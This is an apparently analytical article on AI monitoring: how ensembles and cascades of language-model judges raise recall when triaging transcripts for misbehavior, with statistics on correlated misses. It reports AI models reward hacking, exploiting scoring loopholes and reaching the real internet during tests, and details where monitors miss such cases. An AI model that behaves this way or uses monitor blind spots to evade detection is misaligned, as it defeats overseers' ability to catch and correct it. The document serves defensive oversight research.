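# Judge ensembles and multi-stage cascades for raising recall in transcript triage

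## What is transcript triage, and how much does a single judge miss?

Transcript triage means deciding which records of an AI model's behavior should get a closer look. A transcript contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, written reasoning from one model run. Developers and outside evaluators produce transcripts whenever they test a model, train it or let it work as an agent. A small share of transcripts contain misbehavior, such as cheating on a test or breaking into a system. The usual way to find it is with a judge, a language model that reads each transcript and flags those that appear to show misbehavior. A person or a stronger model then reads the flagged transcripts.

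Triage uses judges because there are too many transcripts for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where a model had reached the real internet during a cybersecurity test, and later widened the search to about 481 million. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and about 1,000 of them set off a moderate-severity alert. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about twelve working years to read the 141,000 and some 40,000 years to read the 481 million. Ten minutes is also a low estimate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research, and the median one ran to more than a million characters, roughly the length of two novels.

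A judge receives an instruction and some or all of a transcript, and returns a yes or no, or a score, sometimes with supporting quotations. The UK AI Security Institute's guide *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls the general tool a "scanner": a function that takes a chosen part of the transcript, such as the tool calls or the reasoning, and turns it into a readable result. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a typical prompt for detecting reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The prompt describes reward hacking in general, explains how the evaluator in this environment behaves, lists known manipulations and asks for a score from 0 to 10. A score at or above a threshold flags the transcript. Lowering the threshold flags more of the bad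 transcripts but also more of the harmless ones, so a judge's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehavior. One judge reads them all, catches 60% of the bad ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 60 | 40 | 100 |
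| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

In this table, the base rate, or the share of all transcripts that are bad, is 0.1%. Recall, the share of bad transcripts that the judge flags, is 60%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags, is 1%. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, is 60 out of 1,059, or about 5.7%.

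Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If half of the transcripts were bad, the same judge would have a precision of 98%. In many test sets for judges, about half of the transcripts are bad, so precision measured on them is almost useless for predicting precision in triage.

A precision of 5.7% is low, but it is a large improvement on having no judge. A reader would find about one bad transcript in every 18 flagged ones, compared with one in every 1,000 chosen at random. The problem is the 40 bad transcripts the judge missed. They make up about one in 2,500 of the 98,941 transcripts it passed, and nobody has any particular reason to open those.

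### Why misses cost more, and why accuracy hides them

If each false alarm takes a reader ten minutes to review, the 999 in the example take about 166 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. That is a lot of time, but the amount is known, and a false alarm takes no more time once the reader closes the file.

A miss can go unnoticed indefinitely. The first three cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed went back as far as April 2026, but the company only began the transcript review that uncovered them on July 23. A fourth incident, from January, stayed unknown until August at the earliest. Those runs lacked Anthropic's usual monitoring, but a transcript that a judge wrongly passes can go unnoticed in much the same way. During training, the damage can also compound. Li and colleagues point out that developers train agents on the automatic scores from research tasks, so an undetected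 hack corrupts the training signal.

False alarms do less harm than misses only while reviewers can read every flagged transcript. A team with 200 hours for review cannot read 10,000 of them, so extra false alarms cause misses, because some bad transcripts are flagged but never read.

Overall accuracy is a bad guide to how well a judge triages transcripts. The judge in the example gives the right verdict on 98,961 transcripts, an accuracy of 99.0%, but a judge that never flags anything gets 99.9%. Agreement with human raters has the same flaw whenever most of the cases are harmless, because it is the same calculation with the raters' labels in place of the truth.

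Real figures also show that a judge's agreement with reference labels can be a misleading guide to how many violations it misses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory between tasks, checked its judge on 855 cases. On authorization violations, the judge's verdicts matched the reference labels 96% of the time, yet it missed 9 of the 64 violations, or 14%. On confidentiality violations, the match was only 89% because of 95 false alarms, but the judge missed just 1 of 62 violations.

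### What counts as one catch

The example counts whole transcripts. A judge can also flag single actions within a transcript, and an investigator may care about incidents that span several transcripts. Recall can differ a great deal depending on which of these is counted.

The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment consist of seven runs, because one incident involved four runs that attacked the same target. A judge that flagged one run from each incident would have a recall of 57% over transcripts and 100% over incidents. Recall over incidents is the relevant measure for finding out that something went wrong, while recall over transcripts is the one to use for removing every bad run from a training set.

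It is harder to say whether a monitor caught an incident when it flags individual actions. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the incidents after the fact. The monitor flagged about half of the actions in the Claude Opus 4.7 attack, which Anthropic counted as a catch. It flagged only around 1% of the actions in the incident where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor probably would not have flagged that incident. Flagging a transcript whenever a single action is flagged can produce many false positives, because small error rates add up over a long run. The median transcript in the collection by Li and colleagues has 264 commands. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one command in 23% of harmless transcripts of that length.

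### AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of single judges, tests 22 language models on 3,010 samples, grouped into 1,505 pairs. Each pair has one task and two responses, one misbehaving and one benign, so a judge cannot do well just by recognizing suspicious-looking tasks.

The construction of the pairs differs by type of misbehavior:

- For safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), Yang and colleagues took harmful requests from a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two responses. They added programming tasks with a secure and an insecure solution.
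- For sycophancy and bias (962 samples), they planted a cue toward a wrong answer in an exam question, such as a user's statement of certainty that the answer is D. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.
- For specification gaming (876 samples), they wrote loopholes into tasks, for example a system that trusts the model's own report on whether its tests passed. Two annotators had to agree that the model had exploited the loophole.

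The judge sees the task and the response and returns true or false. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to around 70% across the 22 models, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Yang and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for four models.

| Judge | Missed, safety | Missed, sycophancy | Missed, gaming | Missed, overall | False alarms, overall |
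|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% | 39% |

Error rates varied by model and by type of misbehavior, which an overall figure does not show. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the safety violations and DeepSeek-V3 missed almost none, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on sycophancy. All four models wrongly flagged about half or more of the benign responses in the specification gaming set, compared with a quarter or fewer in the sycophancy set.

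Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the judge to quote evidence for its verdict. With this prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash missed 7% instead of 15%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Rewording the prompt generally reduced misses but increased false alarms, much as lowering a threshold would, although Qwen3-14B improved slightly on both counts.

These false alarm rates would be too high for triage. With Gemini-2.5-Flash's original rates, the developer in the running example would catch 85 of the 100 bad transcripts but have to read about 36,000 harmless ones. The benchmark almost certainly overstates this problem, because its benign samples are deliberately borderline. Each one answers either a harmful request or a question with bait in it. Most real transcripts are more ordinary, but the benchmark can't show how much lower the false alarm rate would be on them.

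The miss rates also need careful interpretation. In the safety questions, the response labeled "misbehaving" is the one people liked less, which isn't necessarily a violation, so some misses may be labeling errors. The judges were mostly cheap models, and they are old by late 2026. Most samples are short, from tens of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few thousand, and length affects at least some judges. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two did barely better than chance on long sessions, which could not have been predicted from their near-perfect scores on short ones.

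### Newer judges and longer transcripts

Stronger models still have this problem. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published HackBench, a benchmark of 169 transcripts that all contain reward hacking. In 41 of them the hack arose naturally, and in the other 128 a model inserted it into an honest run and adjusted the later output to match. The judge reads the full transcript, with every command numbered, and must return the numbers of the commands that make up the hack. The median transcript has exactly one such command.

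Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models, with an average recall of 72.6% and a precision of 69.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 68.6% but a precision of only 54.8%, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, found just 33.0% of the hacking commands. These figures are for commands rather than transcripts, so a judge that picks the wrong command in a bad transcript scores zero, even though in triage it would still have sent the right transcript to a reader. Recall over transcripts must therefore be at least as high as these numbers, and could be much higher. The benchmark contains no harmless transcripts, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate for transcripts.

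*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, from November 2026, has the best recent figures on how much a single judge misses. Four judges scored 1,577 coding samples, with thresholds meant to hold false positives to 5%.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% |
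| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% |

Kimi K2.5 missed about one hack in eight, even with a prompt that described the environment and listed the tricks to look for. Judges can do far worse in commercial use, as the title of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, suggests. The running example's 60% recall is therefore somewhat low for a good judge looking for a known behavior, but its 1% false positive rate is optimistic.

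Some misses may be unavoidable for any judge that sees only the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a model read the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no records from the machine that hosted the run. It missed 65% of the reward hacks, so it flagged only 35% of them, yet it flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A judge with no signal would flag both at the same rate, so something in the transcripts was misleading this one. *BenchShield* takes the result as proof that the transcript alone carries too little signal, but that can't fully explain it.

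Developers have three main ways to recover part of what a single judge misses. The any-objection rule has a panel of judges read every transcript and flags any that at least one judge flags. In a cascade, a cheap first judge screens every transcript and a more expensive one reads only those the first passes on. Developers can also pair a general judge, which looks for misbehavior of any kind, with behavior-specific judges that each look for one named behavior, such as cheating on a test.

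How much a second judge adds depends on the miss correlation, which is the correlation between two judges' misses on truly bad transcripts. If a second judge in the running example misses the same 40 transcripts as the first, the developer pays for two judges and the panel still catches 60.

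## How much recall is gained by flagging whatever any judge objects to?

Under the any-objection rule, a bad transcript escapes only if every judge on the panel misses it. Panel recall is therefore one minus the probability that they all miss. The simplest case is a panel with independent misses, where one judge's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that all of them miss is then the product of their separate miss rates. For *n* judges with recalls *r*₁ to *r*ₙ,

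panel recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

False positives combine in the same way, because a harmless transcript stays off the reading list only if every judge passes it. With false positive rates *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, and independent errors again,

panel false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

Suppose a panel has two judges like the one in the running example, each with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The panel misses only the bad transcripts that both judges miss, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so it catches 84 of the 100. Both judges pass 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the harmless transcripts, so the panel wrongly flags the other 1.99%, or about 1,990.

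| Independent judges | Bad transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision | False alarms per extra catch, newest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 999 | 5.7% | 17 |
| 2 | 84 | 1,988 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 2,967 | 3.1% | 102 |
| 4 | 97.4 | 3,937 | 2.4% | 252 |

Extra catches fall quickly as judges are added, because a new judge can only catch what the others missed, and after two judges only 16 harmful transcripts are left. Each new judge still adds nearly 1,000 false alarms, because the number of unflagged harmless transcripts barely shrinks.

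Under this rule, adding a judge to the panel can never lower recall, even if the judge is useless. Suppose the second "judge" flags 1% of transcripts at random. On average it catches 0.4 of the 40 missed transcripts, so recall rises to 60.4%, and the developer gets 989 more false alarms. Real judges can be about this bad. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, inserted one fault into each copy, and asked several judges to tell the faulty runs from the clean ones. An 8-billion-parameter model had 99% recall but also flagged all 100 clean runs. Adding it to a panel would bring recall close to 100%, but the panel would be useless for triage because it would flag nearly every transcript.

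### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

Independence is a convenient assumption that often goes unchecked. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, which works out the same formulas for medical tests, says the medical literature commonly assumes independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how the errors of different tests depend on each other. A developer who knows two judges' recalls only from separate evaluations also doesn't know how the judges' errors depend on each other.

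Even when the overlap between judges is unknown, the panel's recall is at least that of its best judge and at most the sum of the judges' individual recalls, capped at 100%. For two judges with 60% recall each, that gives a range of 60% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use. If there are 100 transcripts to catch, the panel's recall is 60% when both judges miss the same 40, and 100% when each judge catches the 40 that the other misses.

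The limits on false positives are much tighter. If both judges wrongly flag the same 999 harmless transcripts, the panel has 999 false alarms, and if they never flag the same one, it has 1,998. If their errors are independent, it has 1,988, which is almost the upper limit. A developer can therefore use the independence formula to plan for false alarms, because the true number won't be much higher. Using it to predict recall is riskier, since true recall could be 24 points lower than the formula predicts.

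### The correlation term

For two judges, one more number fills the gap. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the judges' miss rates and ρ for their miss correlation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability *m* is √(*m*(1 − *m*)), and the probability that both judges miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

This formula adds a correction to the independent result, and the correction is positive when the judges tend to miss the same transcripts. Medical statisticians have used it for decades. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call the any-objection rule the "OR" rule, or "believe the positive". They point out that positive correlation between tests lowers the combined recall when it occurs among the sick, but reduces the combined false positives when it occurs among the healthy.

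For two judges with 60% recall, each standard deviation is about 0.49 and their product is 0.24. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a ρ of 0.39 for the errors of language models on a different task, judging how two sentences relate. If the same value held here, the probability that both judges miss would be 0.16 + 0.39 × 0.24 = 0.254, so panel recall would be about 75% instead of 84%.

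The same correction applies to false alarms. Two independent judges would both flag 0.01% of the harmless transcripts. With a correlation of 0.39, they both flag about 0.40%, so 1.60%, or about 1,600 transcripts, are flagged by at least one judge.

An independent second judge would catch 60% of the 40 transcripts that the first judge missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two medical tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed. If two judges have equal recall, the second catches a share *r*(1 − ρ) of the first one's misses, which here is 0.6 × 0.61, or about 37%. The second judge's overall recall is still 60%, because it catches more than 60% of the transcripts the first judge caught, but those catches don't raise the combined recall.

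A correlation between judges is harder to interpret when they differ in recall, because its maximum is then below 1. The number of cases that two tests both catch can't exceed the number the weaker one catches, a limit that *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses in its simulations. For judges with recalls of 60% and 80%, this caps the correlation at about 0.61, where the weaker judge finds nothing that the stronger one missed. A developer who assumed a maximum of 1 could mistake 0.61 for moderate overlap and keep a judge that adds no recall.

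### What the second judge costs

With both correlations at 0.39, the second judge adds about 15 bad transcripts and 600 false alarms. That is 41 false alarms for each extra bad transcript, compared with about 17 for the first judge. At ten minutes per false alarm, each extra bad transcript takes about seven hours of reading, compared with just under three hours for each one the first judge found.

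It may look odd that the figure is also 41 for independent judges. Correlation cuts the second judge's catches from 24 to 15, but it cuts the false alarms by the same proportion, from 989 to 603. For two judges with identical error rates,

false alarms per extra catch = first judge's ratio × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*) × (1 − ρ_harmless) / (1 − ρ_bad),

where ρ_bad is the miss correlation and ρ_harmless is the correlation between the judges' false alarms. If the two correlations are equal, the last fraction is 1 and they drop out. In the running example the middle fraction is 0.99 / 0.4, so the second judge's finds cost about two and a half times as much as the first's, whatever the overlap.

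The number of false alarms the second judge adds per additional catch changes a lot if the judges' misses and false alarms are correlated to different degrees. With a miss correlation of 0.39 and independent false alarms, the second judge adds 68 false alarms per additional catch. With independent misses and a false-alarm correlation of 0.39, it adds 25. A developer would therefore want a second judge that misses different transcripts from the first but wrongly flags the same harmless ones.

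The middle fraction also means that a second judge adds more false alarms per extra catch when the first judge is good. Kimi K2.5, the best of the four judges in the reward-hacking test described earlier, had 87.1% recall and a 4.7% false positive rate. In the running example's 100,000 transcripts, those rates would produce 54 false alarms per catch. Adding Qwen3 235B, with 67.3% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate, would raise panel recall to about 96% if the two judges' errors were independent. Each of the nine or so extra catches would come with about 380 more false alarms. That may still be worth it for a serious behavior, but the nine-point gain in recall doesn't account for those false alarms.

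A transcript that only one judge flags is also less likely to be bad than one that both flag. In the correlated version of the example, both judges flag 45 bad and about 400 harmless transcripts, so about one in ten of these is bad. Only one of the two judges flags another 29 bad and 1,200 harmless transcripts, or about one bad in 42. *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* reports a similar drop for pairs of reviewers who screened more than 22,000 records of research papers. When both reviewers thought a record potentially relevant, 81% turned out to be eligible, compared with 22% when they disagreed. The disagreements were worth checking, but a reader short of time should start with the transcripts that both judges flagged.

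Some companies have decided that the extra false alarms aren't worth it. MagicSchool, an education company, runs 21 language-model evaluators on its product, and *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that real failures became so rare that false alarms outnumbered them even at a 1% false positive rate. MagicSchool's panels stop at the first judge that passes a response, so they flag only what every judge objects to. Under that rule, two independent judges from the running example would catch just 36 bad transcripts, with about 10 false alarms. The rule suits a company that wants a short list of egregious failures, but not a developer worried about the 40 transcripts that one judge already misses. Majority votes and averaged scores fall between this rule and flagging whatever any judge objects to.

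### Human reviewers who screen in pairs

Medical researchers have used pairs of readers for years to avoid missing relevant studies. To write a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, they search databases and then screen thousands of abstracts. Most guidance recommends that two people screen each abstract independently, because a relevant study discarded at this stage is usually never reconsidered.

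Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured how much a second reviewer helps. They recruited 280 online volunteers, gave them a training exercise, and had each screen 100 abstracts. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers compared these with the inclusion decisions of two published reviews.

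According to a conference poster by Gartlehner and colleagues, the trial randomized people to a topic, either pharmacology or public health, and not to working alone or in pairs. Its double-screening results therefore combine the decisions of people who read the same abstracts separately, as the judges in a panel do.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, measured | Two reviewers, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
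| Recall | 86.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| False positive rate | 20.8% | 31.3% | 37.3% |

The independent column shows the values predicted by applying the any-objection formulas to the single-reviewer figures. Measured recall was less than a percentage point below the prediction, which falls within the measurement's 95% confidence interval (95.1% to 98.8%). Adding the second reviewer produced about 94% of the recall gain predicted under independence. False positives rose by much less than predicted, which means reviewers often kept the same irrelevant abstracts.

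Solving the two-judge formula for the correlations gives about 0.06 for misses and 0.36 for false alarms, which is nearly ideal for the any-objection rule. If two judges in the running example had these correlations, the second would add 23 catches and 630 false alarms, or 28 false alarms per catch instead of 41.

There is good reason to doubt that two judges will do about as well as independence predicts, because the reference standard probably overstates the pairs' recall. It consists of studies that the original review teams included, so a relevant study that those teams overlooked counts as irrelevant. Studies that nearly everyone misses are the most likely to be absent from the test, and including them would raise the correlation between misses. Transcript benchmarks have the same weakness when their labels come from misbehavior that somebody already noticed.

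Two human reviewers can also miss the same item when the text leaves out information they need. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which double screening still lost 11 of 134 eligible publications because their titles and abstracts were uninformative. A third reader would probably not have caught many of them. A judge given only a transcript is limited in the same way if the evidence of misbehavior is somewhere else.

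The readers differ too. The 280 volunteers came from 60 countries and varied in skill, so pairing them is a good way to get varied mistakes. A developer, by contrast, usually picks from a handful of language models with similar training. The gain also depends on the first reader's skill. Waffenschmidt and colleagues reviewed earlier evaluations and found that experienced screeners missed a median of 3% of relevant studies and less experienced ones 13%, so a second reader has much less to find after an expert.

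Finally, the false positive rates in the trial would be far too high for triage. A rise from 20.8% to 31.3% is tolerable when the next step is to check a few hundred papers. In the running example, it would mean flagging another 10,500 harmless transcripts to catch about 11 more bad ones. The trial is good evidence that two readers can miss largely different things, but much weaker evidence that two language models will.

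### Repeated tests and repeated samples

A second check raises recall far less when it repeats the first. Fanshawe and colleagues use the example of a bowel cancer test that doctors gave twice to 1,309 patients with symptoms, 10 of whom had cancer. The first test caught 9 of the 10. If the errors were independent, flagging patients who tested positive either time would have raised recall to 99%. But the second test missed the same patient, so recall stayed at 90%, and it added 48 false positives. With only 10 cancers, these recall figures are imprecise.

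*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest language-model counterpart to the human screening study. The team tested models that are now old, alone and combined with each other or with people, on 800 records from medical reviews. Sixty-six combinations found every eligible study, with a precision of at most 45.8%. GPT-3.5 alone also found every eligible study, with 45.8% precision, so the result can't show that combining models helped. Under an any-objection rule, any panel containing GPT-3.5 would have perfect recall on those records and could not be more precise than GPT-3.5 alone.

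Mohammadi's support-desk experiment tests this more directly on agent transcripts, though its panel is one 14-billion-parameter model sampled three times. The relevant fault is an invented promise at the end of the agent's reply, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription when the run shows no cancellation. A majority vote caught 8 of 50 such faults. Flagging a run if any sample objected caught 18 (36%), while false alarms rose from 1 to 2 in 100 clean runs.

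Flagging whatever any sample objected to more than doubled recall with one extra false alarm, but all three samples still missed 32 of the 50 faults. From the vote counts, a single sample must have caught between 17% and 23% of the faults. Three independent samples with that recall would have caught between 43% and 54%, compared with the 36% actually caught. The exact figures could easily change, because Mohammadi chose the any-objection rule after seeing the votes and the 50 faults use only four different sentences. If the rate of one extra false alarm per 100 clean runs held up in the running example, a reader would have to review roughly another 1,000 harmless transcripts.

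## How much of the gain is lost when judges miss the same transcripts?

In the running example, a miss correlation of 0.39 cuts the second judge's gain in recall from 24 points to about 15. But the 0.39 comes from a task with no misbehavior. Also, for panels of three or more judges, pairwise correlations alone aren't enough to calculate recall.

### How often language models make the same errors

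The 0.39 is Kohli's average over nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine models with independent errors would almost never all be wrong on the same pair.

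Some of those 51 were probably not real mistakes, since 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Kohli's results still imply a correlation of about 0.30 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Two other language inference datasets gave 0.35 and 0.33, and a test of choosing the better of two responses gave 0.44. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

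*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap on a very different task. Seven models, each with three prompts, judged whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. Across 12,726 products, the average error correlation between these 21 configurations was 0.36. It was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

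The true correlation could be higher, because the reference labels in this study depend partly on the judges. The team accepted a product's original label whenever most of the judges agreed with it, and 86% of the labels were never checked by a person. If all 21 configurations accept a wrong label, it therefore counts as correct, and their shared error doesn't appear in the data. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous cases and found nothing to correct, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

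These averages also mix misses with false alarms. When Kohli split the items by their correct answer, the correlation was 0.48 among contradictions and 0.47 among implications, but about 0.34 among the rest. A developer who used the pooled 0.39 for a panel that looks for contradictions would underestimate how much the judges' misses overlap.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is more relevant to triage because it measures how often two models accept the same false claim, much as two judges might both pass a bad transcript. Across 15 open-weight models, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Independent errors would have produced 9.3%, so the correlation between errors, which averaged only 0.25, added 4 percentage points.

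The team also tested probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its answer. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the better one had accepted. It would have rejected roughly three-quarters if their errors had been independent, so by that measure correlation removed almost half of the second probe's value.

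Correlation can be much higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. That figure isn't directly comparable to 0.39, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that 0.39 applies to language models on every task.

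### Do abler models err more alike?

Two large studies from 2025 found that the best models also make the most similar errors. This could be a problem for judge panels, because a developer would naturally build one from the best models available.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In the study's regression, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, while having the same developer added 2 percentage points.

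That 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that a second judge repeats the first one's miss. A yes-or-no judge can miss a bad transcript in only one way, so by this measure any two judges that both miss it agree 100% of the time. The relevant figure for triage is how often both judges miss the same bad transcript.

The measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) carries over better. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. For yes-or-no verdicts, this measures whether the two models' errors fall on the same items. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers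 in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both question sets tested. Hard questions explained little of the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models and found average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of benchmarks. Its pool of 15 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also some cheap models, so we can't tell from these figures whether the trend has continued. But they suggest that correlations of around 0.4 aren't limited to older models.

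Better judges are still worth choosing even if they err more alike. Suppose two judges each have 80% recall instead of 60%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6 instead of 0.39. They both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of the bad transcripts, so panel recall is about 86%, well above the 75% of the weaker pair. But the second judge adds only 6 points of recall, compared with 15 in the weaker pair, so the case for adding another judge weakens as judges improve.

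### Effective votes

Kohli and Scarinci and colleagues both summarize the overlap as a number of effective votes. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula for effective votes comes from survey statistics. If *n* judges are equally noisy and independent, averaging their verdicts divides the variance of the error by *n*. If their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. Kohli's nine judges amount to 2.18 effective votes, and the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* to about 2.6. Adding judges cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is also about 2.6 for Kohli's panel.

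The effective number of votes is a useful measure for averaged scores and also for majority votes, because a majority verdict depends on the share of judges that are wrong, and a share is an average. Kohli's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, it was right on 77.7%, compared with 84.2% for the best model. But the effective number of votes doesn't fully determine how well a majority vote performs. The *SynthAVE* panel had barely more effective votes than Kohli's, yet its majority reached 95% accuracy, compared with 92% for the best single configuration, although the panel's accuracy is inflated because the labels rely on its own verdicts.

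Unlike an average, the any-objection rule misses a transcript only when every judge misses it. In Kohli's data, the best model was wrong on 282 items, and at least one of the other eight models was right on 231 of them. A panel worth "two votes" therefore contained a correct answer to 82% of its best member's errors. An any-objection rule could use these correct answers, most of which the majority vote lost, but it would also pass on every judge's false alarms.

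### The same correlation, very different recall

Suppose every judge in the running example has 60% recall, and the misses of any two judges have a correlation of 0.375, close to Kohli's figure. Two judges together then catch 75% of the bad transcripts. The recall of a larger panel depends on why the judges miss the same transcripts, and there are two simple possibilities.

One is that a fifth of the bad transcripts are invisible to every judge, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the transcript at all. Each judge misses a quarter of the others, independently. A single judge's miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, as required, and the chance that *n* judges all miss is

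0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ.

The other possibility is that difficulty varies smoothly. Each bad transcript has its own probability of slipping past a judge, and for a given transcript the judges err independently. A beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe how these probabilities are spread. With an average of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.375, its two parameters are 2/3 and 1, and the chance that *n* judges all miss simplifies to

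2 / (3*n* + 2).

| Judges | Effective votes | Recall if independent | Recall if a fifth are invisible | Recall if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 94% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 99% | 80% | 88% |
| 9 | 2.25 | over 99.9% | 80% | 93% |

The last two columns have the same single-judge recall, pairwise correlations and number of effective votes, but their recall with nine judges differs by 13 percentage points. Putting 2.25 effective votes into the independence formula gives a recall of 87%, which is wrong for both columns.

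If no judge can catch a fifth of the bad transcripts, going from three judges to nine adds about one catch, and the developer should spend the money on something else. If difficulty varies smoothly, the same six extra judges add 11 catches. It is then worth running more judges even on the hardest transcripts, because each judge has some chance of catching them.

Chen proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail. Each pair of the three judges here jointly misses 25% of the bad transcripts, so all three can jointly miss at most 25%. They must also jointly miss at least 10%, because each judge misses only 40% but its overlaps with the other two add up to 50%. Panel recall could therefore be anything from 75% to 90%.

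Kohli's results for nine models allow a rough check of which of the two possibilities is more realistic, because they include how many items all nine got wrong and how many all nine got right. The actual counts were 51 and 290. A beta distribution with the same average error rate and correlation predicts 47 and 288, a close fit for a model with two parameters. If some items had been impossible for every model and the rest equally hard, all nine would have been wrong on about 158 items and right on only about 116.

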